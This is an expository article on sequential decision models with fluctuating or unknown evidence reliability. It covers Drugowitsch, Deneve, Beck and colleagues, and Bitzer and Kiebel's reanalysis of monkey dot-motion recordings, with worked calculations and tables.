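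In the limit of very fast change, the weighted evidence accumulates at the rate set by the mean reliability, k̄, so the best bound is the one for k̄. With k̄ = 0.4, this bound is 83% certainty at all times. An observer whose current reliability is 0.1 should therefore stop at 62% certainty if the reliability hardly changes and at 83% if it changes very fast. An observer whose current reliability is 1 should stop at 94% in the first case and 83% in the second.

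Drugowitsch and colleagues found that a lower mean reliability or a higher cost of time lowers the bound. When the aim is to maximise reward per unit time over many trials, a longer pause between trials raises the bound, because there are fewer chances to earn a reward and each deserves more care. An extra delay after errors also raises it. The spread σ has very little effect on the bound, although it strongly affects how badly simpler policies perform.

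### Adding up unweighted readings

The best policy is hard to compute and possibly hard for a brain to implement. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore compared it with two simpler policies, choosing the best bound for each at every combination of mean, spread and speed.

The standard drift-diffusion model adds up the raw readings and stops when their total, X, reaches a fixed bound. It does almost as well as the best policy if the reliability is constant within each trial. The log odds are then 2kX, so a fixed bound on X corresponds to a bound on belief that rises with k, much as the best bound does.

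The policy breaks down when reliability fluctuates during the trial, because the same raw total can then correspond to very different beliefs. The damage is greatest when the changes are both fast and wide. For very fast change, the loss has a simple formula. The fluctuating noise variance 1/k averages out over the trial, and for a gamma distribution the unweighted total ends up with a signal-to-noise ratio of

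k̄ (1 − σ²/k̄²),

compared with k̄ for the weighted total. Putting these two ratios into Wald's formulas, with k̄ = 0.4 and c = 0.1, gives the following results.

| Spread σ as a share of the mean | Signal-to-noise ratio kept by unweighted total | Net reward, unweighted | Net reward, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The unweighted total performs poorly because it counts the noisiest moments as much as the more reliable ones. With a spread of 0.8, noise from those moments obscures most of what the observer learned from the reliable ones.

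According to Drugowitsch and colleagues, the best policy earns at least twice the expected reward of the diffusion model in the worst cases. This is plausible if they mean the reward above what guessing earns. In the last row of the table, the weighted policy earns 0.20 more than guessing and the unweighted policy earns 0.09 more, a ratio of 2.3. They can't mean the total reward in the task as they describe it, because guessing immediately earns 0.5 and no policy can earn more than 1.

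### Weighting correctly but always stopping at the same certainty

The other simple policy weights each reading by its reliability, as it should, but stops at the same belief whatever the current reliability. Drugowitsch and colleagues had used this rule themselves in an earlier model. It does well when reliability changes quickly, since the best bound is then nearly flat, and also when trials are generally easy or the spread is small. It loses most when reliability changes slowly and varies widely. (One sentence in their paper names rapid change as the problem for this policy, but their results and their explanation both point to slow change.)

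The earlier example with four constant noise levels shows how large this loss can be. An observer who knew the reliability earned 0.751 per trial, and one who used a fixed bound on the raw total earned 0.724. An observer who uses the best constant bound on belief, which is 74%, earns only 0.633. On the clearest trials, this observer stops after an average of 16 milliseconds with 26% errors, although waiting another tenth of a second would have removed nearly all of them. On the noisiest trials, reaching 74% certainty takes so long (more than a second) that the observer would have done better by guessing.

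An observer who weights the evidence perfectly can therefore do worse than one who ignores the noise level, if reliability stays constant within each trial and the observer doesn't adapt the bound. Weighting is useful mainly when reliability changes within a trial.

People are both faster and more accurate when the stimulus is stronger, which is also evidence against a constant bound on belief. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* points out that such a bound would make people equally accurate at all stimulus strengths, with only their speed varying. *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* takes the rising accuracy as a sign that viewers apply the same criterion to all motion strengths. However, a bound that increases with reliability would also make accuracy rise, so we can't tell from this pattern whether viewers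 estimate the reliability or simply add up raw readings.

### What the model assumes about the observer's knowledge

All these results depend on the observer knowing k exactly at every instant, which the model allows because an observer can determine the variance of an ideal Wiener process instantly.

One reviewer of the paper objected that the proof seems to treat the variance as constant over very short intervals, although the reliability is changing. Drugowitsch and colleagues replied that k changes continuously, so it is practically constant over a short enough interval, and even that interval contains as many independent samples as one likes. This answer is sound for the mathematical model. They conceded that the process isn't necessarily physically realistic and that estimating the reliability would in practice involve "some time lag and uncertainty". They expected this to change their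 results quantitatively but not qualitatively. They add in the paper that people can estimate reliability from trial to trial, but that it is unclear how quickly they do so.

The window formula for drifting noise can be used to estimate roughly how large the changes could be. Near the average reliability, the variance of ln s² grows by about 2ησ²/k̄² per second. With η = 2 per second and a spread σ of half the mean k̄, this rate is 1 per second, the same as in the earlier example with independent samples every 20 milliseconds, where a 200-millisecond window kept the error tolerable.

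With η = 16 per second and a spread of 0.8 times the mean, the rate is about 20 per second. The best window shrinks to about 45 milliseconds, or roughly two samples, and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of more than two. A rough calculation suggests that weights based on such estimates would achieve a little over half the signal-to-noise ratio of exact weights, compared with 36% without weights. The unweighted diffusion model does worst when the reliability changes fast and widely, which is also when a realistic observer would find it hardest to do better.

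### What a hidden reliability adds

If the observer has to infer the reliability, the belief about direction and a single best guess at k are no longer enough. Suppose, for example, that m is 1, the noise variance of a reading is either 1 or 4, and both directions and both variances are equally likely at first. The first reading is 1. By Bayes' rule, the dots now move right with probability 77%, and the variance is 1 with probability 59%. But the probability of each variance now depends on the direction. If the dots move right, the reading equals its expected value, and the variance is 1 with probability 67%. If they move left, the reading is two units from its expected value, and that probability is only 31%.

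The observer therefore has to track the joint probability of each combination of direction and noise level. With two noise levels there are four combinations, and the observer needs to track only three numbers because the probabilities add up to one. On a grid with 200 values for each number, the dynamic programme would grow from 40,000 states to 8 million. If the reliability can take any positive value, the observer needs a curve of probabilities for each direction.

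When each reading carries little information about direction, the link between the two questions is weak, and a shorter summary is nearly sufficient. It consists of the belief about direction, the estimated reliability and the uncertainty of that estimate. Drugowitsch's tutorial suggests a similar approach, in which the bound depends on the estimated reliability. But the estimate is poor at the start of a trial and improves quickly, so the best bound would again depend on elapsed time until the uncertainty settled.

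Hidden reliability also brings back the need to revise old weights. If the readings start to vary widely just after one that favoured right, the noise was probably already high when that reading arrived, so the observer should now give it less weight than before. This revision matters most when the noise changes slowly, because later readings are then better evidence of how noisy the earlier ones were.

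Sophie Deneve's 2012 model estimates a hidden reliability but, according to Drugowitsch and colleagues, combines it with a stopping rule meant for constant reliability. *Of monkeys and men* notes that if a signal's strength changes, a decision-maker would have to keep updating an estimate of how much information is arriving. It adds that experiments on how people form and use this estimate were lacking.

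### Changes that the observer can see coming

Experimenters can avoid the estimation problem by telling people when the quality of the evidence will change. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, calculated the best bounds for an observer who knows that the signal-to-noise ratio will change once, half a second into the trial, and by how much. The bound then depends on time, because an observer who knows that the evidence will soon improve has a reason to wait. A single rise or fall in quality always shifted responses in one direction. Known changes in reward were more disruptive. If the reward was about to rise sharply, the best policy was not to respond until it had risen.

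They also analysed a hidden change in the reward rather than in the evidence. The reward switched at random between a high and a low value, and the observer had to infer the current value from a separate stream of clues. The observer therefore needs to track beliefs about both the reward and the correct answer. Hidden reliability is harder, because the observer has to infer both the reliability and the correct answer from the same readings.

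Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, tested whether people adjust their bounds. Participants watched a pigeon on a screen take five random steps per second, biased towards one of two piles of seeds. They pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it was heading for. The pigeon's position was the running total of the evidence, so the experimenters could read off the bound on each trial instead of inferring it from a model.

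In one group of 60 people, the signal-to-noise ratio changed once per trial, and a progress bar showed when the change would come. People set higher bounds after the ratio improved than after it worsened. The amount each person moved the bound correlated only weakly with the reward the move would bring (0.34 for improvements and 0.26 for declines).

In another group, the computer chose a high or a low signal-to-noise ratio at random for each trial without announcing it. The best policy was to use a higher bound on the clearer trials, but people used about the same bound on both. Kalburge and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to adjust because good bounds earned only slightly more than mediocre ones. Another likely reason is that the two kinds of trial differed in the average size of the steps towards the goal, not in their scatter. An observer can learn the average step size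 only slowly, but could have detected a difference in scatter sooner. The experiment is good evidence that people can adapt their bounds to a reliability they have been told about, but it doesn't test how they respond to noise they have to estimate.

### When the observer can choose the reliability

Observers can sometimes influence how good their evidence is, for example by paying closer attention or turning up a lamp. *A sequential testing problem with signal control* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and Groenewald, 2025) lets the observer set the signal intensity u at every moment. Each second adds a fixed penalty c plus a penalty φ(u) that depends on the intensity.

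One might expect the observer to look harder when the evidence is balanced, or when the belief is close to a bound. Campbell and colleagues proved that the best intensity is constant. The time needed to reach a given certainty is proportional to 1/u², so the cost of getting there is proportional to

(φ(u) + c)/u².

The observer should choose the intensity that minimizes this ratio, whatever the current belief. Doubling the intensity quarters the time, so it is worthwhile if the total cost per second rises less than fourfold. With the intensity fixed, the problem becomes Wald's again and the best bounds on belief are constant. If the ratio has no minimum, there is no best policy. For example, if φ(u) is proportional to u² and the intensity has no upper limit, a slightly stronger signal is always slightly better.

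In the 2014 model, the bound moves because the environment changes the reliability and the observer can only react. An observer who controls the reliability, at a cost that stays constant throughout the trial, has no reason to vary the reliability or the bound. Campbell and colleagues also assume that the observer knows exactly how informative each intensity is, so their result doesn't remove the need to estimate the noise.

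The way an answer is scored can also change how the bounds depend on reliability. *A Bayesian sequential soft classification problem for a Brownian motion's drift* (2025) considers an observer who reports a probability instead of choosing one side. If the signal is too weak, the two bounds meet and the observer should answer without looking. When the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, this happens if k is below 4c. An observer who must choose left or right should always look at least briefly, because even a little evidence improves the choice over a coin flip.

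## How could a brain infer the choice and the reliability within one trial?

In *Making Decisions with Unknown Sensory Reliability* (2012), Sophie Deneve argues that the match between Wald's test and the drift-diffusion model hides a "chicken and egg" problem. To weight the evidence and set the threshold, the brain must know how reliable its sensory signals are. It could estimate this from how often the signals indicated the right answer, but it learns the answer only after the decision. If the coherence changes from trial to trial, that feedback comes too late to be useful.

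Deneve proposes that the brain infers the direction and the reliability together. An older proposal, *Probabilistic Population Codes for Bayesian Decision Making* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2008), avoids the need to infer reliability. It describes sensory neurons whose firing already contains the right weights, so the brain only has to add up spikes.

### Inferring both from the same spikes

In Deneve's model, sensory neurons fire at random, at rates that depend on the direction and clarity of the motion. In a simple case, there are two groups of neurons, one preferring rightward motion and the other leftward. Suppose that 80% of the spikes come from the group that prefers the true direction on easy trials, and 60% on hard trials. Each spike is then like a flip of the biased coin in Wald's problem, except that the observer doesn't know how biased the coin is.

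As in the earlier example with two possible noise levels, the observer keeps a probability for each combination of direction and difficulty and updates it by Bayes' rule. Here, the observer does this after every spike. The table shows the probabilities after ten spikes if all four combinations were equally likely at the start.

| Spikes from the right and left groups | Right, easy | Right, hard | Left, hard | Left, easy |
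|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 6 and 4 | 19% | 55% | 24% | 1% |
| 5 and 5 | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |

Adding the first two columns gives the belief that the dots move right, and adding the two "easy" columns gives the belief that the trial is easy. With five spikes from each group, the observer knows nothing about the direction but is 88% sure that the trial is hard. The observer can therefore judge reliability from how well the spikes agree with one another, without learning which answer was right.

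Eight spikes against two would give odds of 4,096 to 1 for rightward motion if the observer knew the trial was easy, and 11 to 1 if the observer knew it was hard. The joint calculation gives 40 to 1. This is much closer to the figure for a hard trial, because leftward motion could plausibly produce these spikes only by chance on a hard trial.

### A weight that changes during the trial

Deneve describes the result as a diffusion to a bound in which the weight of the sensory input changes over time. The weight starts at the same value on every trial because the observer doesn't yet know how hard the trial will be. It then rises on easy trials and falls on hard ones.

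The speed of this change depends on how reliability affects the spikes. In the example, reliability changes the difference between the two groups' firing rates but not the total number of spikes. When there are many spikes, the difference in spike counts behaves like the raw sum X, with a known noise level and an unknown signal strength. Drugowitsch solved this problem with a Gaussian prior, so his formula for the belief also gives the weight of a new reading, which is how much the log odds change per unit of X. The next table shows an easy trial (k = 16 per second) and a hard one (k = 0.25), assuming that X grows at its average rate and that the prior variance v is 4.

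| Time since the trial began | Weight on the easy trial | Weight on the hard trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 ms | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 200 ms | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 500 ms | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 s | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Reliability known from the start | 8 | 1 |

The weights differ by less than a fifth after 200 milliseconds, although one signal is eight times as strong as the other. They separate slowly because signal strength takes longer to learn than direction. On the easy trial, the weight eventually approaches 4 instead of 8 because the observer can always explain the readings a little better by supposing that the motion is leftward but extremely weak.

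An observer would learn faster if clearer motion also increased the total number of spikes, or if the reliability affected the scatter of the readings. Joint inference works in these cases too, with different probabilities in Bayes' rule.

Deneve predicts that early input has more influence on hard trials. An exact observer who knows that the reliability is constant within a trial would not show this at a fixed viewing time, because the belief then depends only on the total input and the elapsed time. When this observer lowers the weight, the lower weight applies to earlier input as well. Early spikes do have more influence if the brain weights each spike on arrival and never revises that weight, or if the viewer often decides before the later spikes arrive, which happens in any model with a bound. Finding that early motion matters more is therefore only weak evidence for a changing weight.

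### A threshold that follows the estimate

The threshold in Deneve's model also changes with the estimated reliability. On hard trials it collapses, so decisions are faster but less accurate than in a standard diffusion model. On easy trials it rises, so decisions are slower but much more accurate. With the earlier reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.32 per second, the best bound for a known reliability is 95% certainty when k is 4 per second, 99% when k is 16 and 60% when k is 0.25. An observer who expects k to be about 4 would start at 95% and move towards 99% if the trial seemed easy or 60% if it seemed hard.

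Drugowitsch and colleagues object that this stopping rule, which suits constant reliability, is only a heuristic because it ignores how the reliability will change. The objection applies even if the true reliability is constant, because the observer's estimate of it still changes. A simple rule would be to put the current expected value of k into the constant-reliability formula at every moment. With the Gaussian prior, this rule continues until the raw total reaches about 1.3 to 1.6 during the first second. The best fixed bound for the same mixture of trials is only about 0.6 and earns 0.71 per trial, whereas a fixed bound of 1.4 earns 0.56, not much more than guessing. The simple rule stops too late because its formula is based on the assumption that the next readings will move the belief as quickly as they would if the reliability were known. A designer could lower the threshold to compensate,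 but the constant-reliability theory doesn't show by how much.

A threshold that rises on easy trials can be consistent with the proof by Ekström and Vaicenavicius that the best bounds on belief never widen. In the Gaussian case, the total and the elapsed time determine both the belief and the estimated strength, so a threshold that follows the estimate is equivalent to one schedule for all trials, easy or hard. For the simple rule, the required certainty falls from 99% after 200 milliseconds to 90% after one second and 70% after two seconds.

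### Motion that is more likely to go one way

An accurate belief is useful when the viewer has other information to combine with the motion. In *Elapsed decision time affects the weighting of prior probability in a perceptual decision task* (2011), Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues made one direction of motion more likely than the other and mixed trials of different coherence. Deneve's model accounts for their findings.

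In a diffusion model with a known signal strength, prior knowledge shifts the starting point towards the more likely choice by a fixed amount. Hanks and colleagues found that this shift isn't enough to explain the choices and reaction times. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area also showed a bias towards the more likely direction that grew during the trial.

Joint inference produces a growing bias because the weight on the sensory evidence falls as the decision takes longer, while the prior odds stay the same. Suppose leftward motion is four times as likely as rightward. With the Gaussian prior for the strength, the raw total needed to make the odds even is 0.60 after a quarter of a second, 0.94 after one second and 1.26 after two. If the brain tracks the raw total, it has to add a bias that increases with time.

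Hanks and colleagues explain the same data without an explicit estimate of reliability. They propose that the brain uses elapsed time to judge how weak the evidence is. The two accounts are hard to distinguish in this task because the coherence is constant within a trial, so an exact observer needs only the total evidence and the elapsed time. The good fit therefore supports the idea that the brain allows for unknown reliability, but not that it calculates a separate estimate.

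### Learning within a fraction of a second

Deneve proposes that neurons could make this inference through fast Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together.

To see why such a rule could work, imagine that the observer already knew the direction z. The average of z times the readings would then be a good estimate of the signal strength. Since z is unknown, the observer can replace it with its expected value, the probability of rightward motion minus the probability of leftward motion, which equals

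tanh(L/2),

where L is the current log odds. An observer who is 97.5% sure of rightward motion multiplies the next reading by 0.95. If the reading also favours right, the product is positive and the estimated strength goes up. If the reading favours left, it goes down. The sensory neurons provide one factor and the neurons that represent the decision provide the other, so the connection between them has everything it needs to adjust itself.

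This rule learns very little at first, because tanh(L/2) is zero when the odds are even. It also depends on its own provisional answer, so a run of misleading spikes at the start can make the input look reliable.

For the weights to help with a half-second decision, the connections must change within a few hundred milliseconds and return to their starting strength before the next trial, which is demanding for a brain. Inferring direction may be easier. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* describes another model by Deneve, in which a single neuron estimates a hidden state that has two possible values and can change over time. Reliability is harder to represent this way because it can take many values.

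### Carrying reliability in the number of spikes

In a probabilistic population code, the activity of a group of neurons represents a probability for every possible value of a stimulus. Beck and colleagues show that such a group can accumulate evidence without losing information just by adding up its spikes, even if the reliability of the evidence varies over time.

Each neuron has a tuning curve, which gives its average firing rate for each direction. Let neuron i fire at the average rate G f_i(z), where f_i is its tuning curve and G is a gain shared by the whole population. The gain is high when the stimulus is reliable. If the number of spikes n_i in a short step δt follows a Poisson distribution and the neurons fire independently, the LLR of all the spike counts is

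Σ n_i ln[f_i(+1)/f_i(−1)] − G δt Σ [f_i(+1) − f_i(−1)].

The gain cancels inside the logarithm because it multiplies both rates. If the population as a whole fires equally often for both directions, the second sum is zero, leaving

LLR = Σ n_i w_i, with w_i = ln[f_i(+1)/f_i(−1)].

Each spike from neuron i therefore has the same weight whatever the reliability. Suppose the neurons that prefer right fire 60 spikes per second during rightward motion and 40 during leftward motion, and the neurons that prefer left do the reverse. Each spike then has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and k is 4 per second. If the gain halves, the rates become 30 and 20. The ratio is still 1.5, so each spike keeps its weight of 0.41, but spikes arrive half as often and k falls to 2 per second. Unreliable moments count less because they produce fewer spikes, even when the gain changes during a trial.

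Adding up spikes with fixed weights is correct if the proper weights don't depend on the gain, even if the neurons don't fire independently or follow an exact Poisson distribution. The proper weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the population's average responses to the two directions. If reliability multiplies all the average rates, variances and covariances by the same factor, the factor cancels and the weights stay the same. Beck and colleagues call firing with this property "Poisson-like".

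*Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* points out that adding up activity assumes that the hidden variable stays the same, and that this kind of population code has difficulty tracking a variable that changes. The direction is constant in a dot-motion trial, so this problem would arise only if the correct answer changed.

Adding up spikes also doesn't determine when to stop. If the best bound depends on the current reliability, the brain still needs to know the gain. It can estimate the gain from the total firing rate, and can do so quickly if the population is large. With 10,000 independent spikes per second, the count in a tenth of a second is accurate to about 3%. Correlated firing would make it less accurate.

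### When reliability doesn't change the gain

Suppose that weaker motion changes the two firing rates from 60 and 40 to 55 and 45. The total stays the same, but the correct weight per spike drops from 0.41 to 0.20. A decision-maker who keeps using the old weight computes twice the true LLR and makes 19% errors when aiming for 5%, the same as one who assumes half the true noise variance.

Coherence has an effect somewhat like this in the middle temporal area. Higher coherence makes neurons fire faster during motion in their preferred direction and more slowly during motion in the opposite direction, whereas a pure gain would raise both rates. As shown earlier, equal weights are still correct when the signal strength is constant but unknown. The sum of the spikes therefore indicates the more likely direction, but it doesn't give the correct degree of certainty.

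A change in noise alone is a greater problem. If the average rates stay at 60 and 40 while fluctuations in the display double the variance of the difference in spike counts, from 100 to 200 per second, the correct weight per spike halves. The average number of spikes doesn't change, so it doesn't indicate that the evidence has become less reliable. As with any unweighted sum, adjusting the bound can't correct this if the noise lasts for only part of the trial. If the fluctuations also excite the neurons, the extra spikes make the evidence look more reliable than before.

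Bitzer and Kiebel (2015), in *The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions*, accept that a population code can make decisions without representing reliability explicitly, but object that this does not explain why reliability should multiply the tuning curves. They interpret the multiplication as the result of the brain adapting its internal estimates of how reliable the measurements are. The brain would then estimate reliability before the evidence reaches the neurons that accumulate it.

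This explanation is possible, but the multiplication could also come directly from the stimulus. If a dimmer display excites every sensory neuron less, the gain falls without the brain estimating the noise. Whether a population code needs such an estimate therefore depends on what makes the evidence unreliable.

### What would tell them apart

The two mechanisms differ most clearly just after a change in noise. Suppose the noise variance quadruples during a trial while the average motion stays the same. The correct weight immediately falls to a quarter of its old value. An experimenter can then add a brief pulse of motion at different times and measure how strongly it influences the choice. The table compares decision-makers who add up spikes from three kinds of sensory population with an observer who estimates the variance using a 200-millisecond running average.

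| Source of the weights | 50 ms after the change | 200 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running estimate of the variance | 60% | 35% | 27% |
| Gain that follows reliability exactly | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Neurons that divide by the standard deviation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gain that ignores the noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A gradual decline would favour estimation, and no decline would favour a gain that ignores the noise. The pulse must be short enough to have little effect on the noise estimate. In later experiments that increased only the noise, behaviour was hard to reconcile with online estimation.

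An experimenter could also change the gain without changing the reliability, for example by adjusting the display's brightness within a range where the dots remain equally informative. A decision-maker who adds up spikes would treat the brighter motion as stronger evidence. One who estimates reliability from the firing rate would make the same mistake at first, but could correct it after noticing that the extra spikes were no more consistent with one another.

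Another test is whether past stimuli affect the estimate of reliability. A pure population code takes reliability from the current response alone, while an observer who estimates a slowly changing reliability should also use earlier signals. In *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, people combined sounds with visual signals whose noise changed either continuously or in occasional jumps. The weight they gave each sense depended on past as well as current noise, much as if they kept a running average that gave older signals gradually less weight. This is evidence against a purely instantaneous code, at least for combining the senses, but it doesn't show that people update their estimate of reliability while accumulating evidence for a single choice.

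Behaviour alone may not reveal where the estimate is made. Sensory neurons take time to adapt, so a population whose gain follows the noise with a delay could produce the same gradual decline as a running estimate in the decision circuit. An experimenter would have to record from the sensory neurons during the pulse to distinguish the two. If their response to the pulse shrinks as much as the pulse's influence on the choice, the evidence is already weighted when it leaves them. If their response stays the same while the influence shrinks, a later stage must be changing the weight.

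## Where does the figure of a few hundred milliseconds come from, and does it follow?

Bitzer and Kiebel took the data for their 2015 paper from another laboratory, which had published accuracy, reaction times and neural recordings for two monkeys on the dot-motion task. They argued that only a brain that estimates reliability within each trial could have produced these results. In their reply to the conference reviewers, they called this conclusion "definitely not main stream" and said that most experimenters would assume the opposite.

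### The case against estimating reliability

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2007), in *Neurobiology of Decision Making*, set out the view that Bitzer and Kiebel oppose. As in Gold and Shadlen's scheme, the momentary evidence is the difference in firing rate between neurons that prefer upward and downward motion, and how much weight it should get depends on the coherence. A difference of one spike per second in favour of "up" is weak evidence when the motion is weak, because downward motion produces it almost as often as upward motion does, but strong evidence when the motion is strong, because downward motion would then rarely produce it.

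The earlier formula weights each reading by 2m/s². If the signal strength m is proportional to coherence and the noise stays the same, a reading at 25.6% coherence should get eight times the weight of the same reading at 3.2%. The brain doesn't know the coherence when the trial begins, so Shadlen and colleagues conclude that it has no proper way to carry out the SPRT in this task.

They also warn against averaging each reading's evidence separately over all the coherences that might occur. Here the coherence stays the same until the decision, so the averaging has to cover the whole sequence of readings at once. Averaging each reading separately would be right if the coherence changed from one reading to the next. They consider averaging over the whole sequence too cumbersome for a brain, although with a Gaussian prior for the signal strength it requires only the running total and the elapsed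 time.

In their own account, the brain uses the simple rule described earlier, a fixed bound on the raw total, and adjusts the bound to suit its aims. They argue that this rule explains both the reaction times and the error rates, although the bound doesn't correspond to any one degree of certainty.

Shadlen and colleagues were considering variations in signal strength. They note in passing that less reliable evidence needn't slow the accumulation if a change in variance makes it less reliable. Bitzer and Kiebel treat a change in coherence as such a change in variance.

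### Coherence as a change in noise

In Bitzer and Kiebel's model, the brain receives a series of Gaussian readings with a mean of +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. Coherence changes only the variance, which falls as coherence rises. The variance includes noise from both the display and the brain.

The observer weights the readings according to an assumed variance, which may be wrong. Let r be the assumed reliability, meaning one divided by the assumed variance, and let s² be the true variance. With m = 1, the LLR of a reading x is 2rx, and the running total follows

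dL = 2 r z dt + 2 r s dW.

The drift is 2r and the diffusion, which is the size of the random movements, is 2rs. Both are proportional to the reliability that the observer assumes. (Bitzer and Kiebel's own formulas contain extra factors of the time step, because they keep the mean of each reading at 1 however short the step is.)

Experimenters who use the drift-diffusion model usually don't specify how the brain computes the evidence. They fit a drift to the behaviour at each coherence, and nearly always find that it rises with coherence. Under Bitzer and Kiebel's assumptions, the mean reading is the same at every coherence, so the drift can rise only if the observer uses a larger r on trials with higher coherence. Bitzer and Kiebel conclude that the standard model already relies, implicitly, on estimates of reliability.

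### Fitting the monkeys' choices

The data come from *Decision-making with multiple alternatives* (Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen, 2008). Two monkeys chose between two or four directions of motion while the experimenters recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area. Bitzer and Kiebel used the two-choice results, which are averages over 15,937 trials. They left out the coherence levels at which the monkeys guessed or made no errors, because the model has no unique fit at those levels. They also subtracted 200 milliseconds from each mean reaction time to allow for processes other than the decision.

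Five coherences remain in their table, though they mention six in the text. One of the five, 12%, is not among the motion strengths that Churchland and colleagues list in their methods, but the other four show the same pattern.

Let v be the drift, D the diffusion and b the bound. The accuracy A and the mean decision time T then give two equations:

2vb/D² = ln(A/(1 − A)) and b/v = T/(2A − 1).

At 3.2% coherence, the monkeys were right on 63% of trials and took 413 milliseconds on average to decide. The first equation gives 0.53 and the second 1.59 seconds. With the diffusion set to 1 and time measured in seconds, the drift is 0.41 and the bound 0.65. At 25.6% coherence, the monkeys were right on 99% of trials and took 240 milliseconds, which gives a drift of 3.06 and a bound of 0.75. The table gives the results for all five coherences.

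| Coherence | Correct choices | Mean decision time | Drift | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 63% | 413 ms | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 6.4% | 76% | 390 ms | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 9% | 79% | 380 ms | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 12% | 89% | 335 ms | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 25.6% | 99% | 240 ms | 3.06 | 0.75 |

The drift is nearly proportional to the coherence, rising 7.5-fold as the coherence rises eightfold. The bound rises by only 15%, mostly at the highest coherence, where the fit is sensitive to rounding. An accuracy of 98.5% would give a bound of 0.72 there, and 99.5% would give 0.80.

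Part of the rise may come from an urgency signal, which Bitzer and Kiebel's model leaves out. Churchland and colleagues found that firing rates climbed over time even when none of the dots moved together. In their fitted model, firing rates have to rise by 49 spikes per second to trigger a choice. If we count time from the start of the accumulation, urgency supplies about 22 spikes per second on a typical easy trial, after 240 milliseconds, and 26 on a typical hard one, after 413 milliseconds. The evidence then has to supply about 26 on the easy trial and 22 on the hard one, a difference of 17%.

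### Three versions of one fit

Multiplying the drift, the diffusion and the bound by the same number changes neither the choices nor the decision times. Behaviour therefore determines only two of the three parameters, and whoever fits the model has to fix the remaining one by convention. Bitzer and Kiebel compare three conventions:

- The standard version keeps the diffusion the same at every coherence, as in the table.
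- The fixed-bound version keeps the bound the same. The drift then rises 6.5-fold and the diffusion falls by 13%.
- The fixed-drift version keeps the drift the same. The bound then falls 6.5-fold from the lowest coherence to the highest, and the diffusion falls 7.5-fold.

In their model the drift is 2r, so the first two versions describe a brain whose assumed reliability rises with coherence. The fixed-drift version is meant to describe a brain that ignores reliability. All three reproduce the accuracies and mean decision times equally well, because they are the same fit in different units. Bitzer and Kiebel therefore use the neural recordings to choose between them, assuming that the firing rates represent the running total.

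Churchland and colleagues had reported that just before the monkey looked at the target a neuron represented, the neuron's firing rate was about the same at every coherence. They had also reported that earlier in the trial, between 190 and 320 milliseconds after the motion began, firing rates climbed at a speed that increased roughly linearly with coherence.

Bitzer and Kiebel simulated each version and averaged the paths that ended at the upper bound, using 5,000 trials. The standard and fixed-bound versions reproduced both findings, but the fixed-drift version reproduced neither. Its average path ended at a much higher level on hard trials than on easy ones, and also climbed faster.

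The faster climb occurs, even though the drift is the same on every trial, because the average includes only paths that ended at the upper bound. On a hard trial, many of these paths reached it through favourable noise, so on average they rise faster than the drift alone would produce. Their initial slope is v/(2A − 1), which is 3.8 times the drift at 3.2% coherence and almost equal to it at 25.6%. Churchland and colleagues' main analysis included all trials with a given direction of motion, whatever the monkey chose. Averaged that way, the fixed-drift version would start with the same slope at every coherence, which also contradicts the recordings.

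Bitzer and Kiebel concede that researchers may have found such neurons because they were looking for cells that behave like the standard model. They think this is unlikely because other studies have often found the same pattern. Churchland and colleagues selected their neurons in separate eye-movement tasks, in which the monkey waited before looking at a single target, so the selection didn't directly favour neurons whose firing depended on coherence.

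### What an observer without an estimate would do

The fixed-drift version is a poor model of a brain that doesn't know the reliability. Its bound is 6.5 times as high at the lowest coherence as at the highest, and a brain could set such a bound only if it knew how hard the trial was. Without an estimate of reliability, it would have to use the same weight and bound on every trial.

If coherence changes only the noise, this observer's mean decision time is proportional to 2A − 1. Its decisions would then take 3.8 times as long at 25.6% coherence as at 3.2%, because the stronger noise at 3.2% drives the raw total to a bound sooner. The monkeys' decisions were instead 42% shorter at 25.6%. Under this assumption about coherence, Bitzer and Kiebel could have ruled out a brain without a reliability estimate from the monkeys' decision times alone, without the neural data.

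However, their argument implies an estimate that is not very accurate. With a fixed mean, a drift that rises 7.5-fold at constant diffusion requires the true noise variance to fall by a factor of 7.5 squared, or 56. The correct weight would then rise 56-fold. The weight in the standard version rises only 7.5-fold because its observer divides each reading by the standard deviation of the noise, as the fly's motion-sensitive neuron approximately does, instead of by the variance.

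If the brain had used the correct weight, the running total would be the true LLR. The bound would then be 0.53 at 3.2% coherence and 4.60 at 25.6%, and the neurons' final firing rates should have differed accordingly. They didn't, so the recordings are evidence against both a total of exact LLRs and the fixed-drift version. At best, they support the idea that the brain partly corrects for reliability.

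### How the time scale enters

Bitzer and Kiebel infer the figure of a few hundred milliseconds from the mean decision times, which range from 240 to 413 milliseconds. They didn't measure how long the estimate takes. They reason that the brain couldn't have known the coherence before the trial, because it changed unpredictably, but that the coherence still affected how the brain weighted the evidence. The brain must therefore have estimated the coherence before the decision ended.

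A few hundred milliseconds is an upper limit, so the true time could be much shorter. The limit also depends on the task. If the monkeys had taken two seconds to decide, the same argument would have given two seconds.

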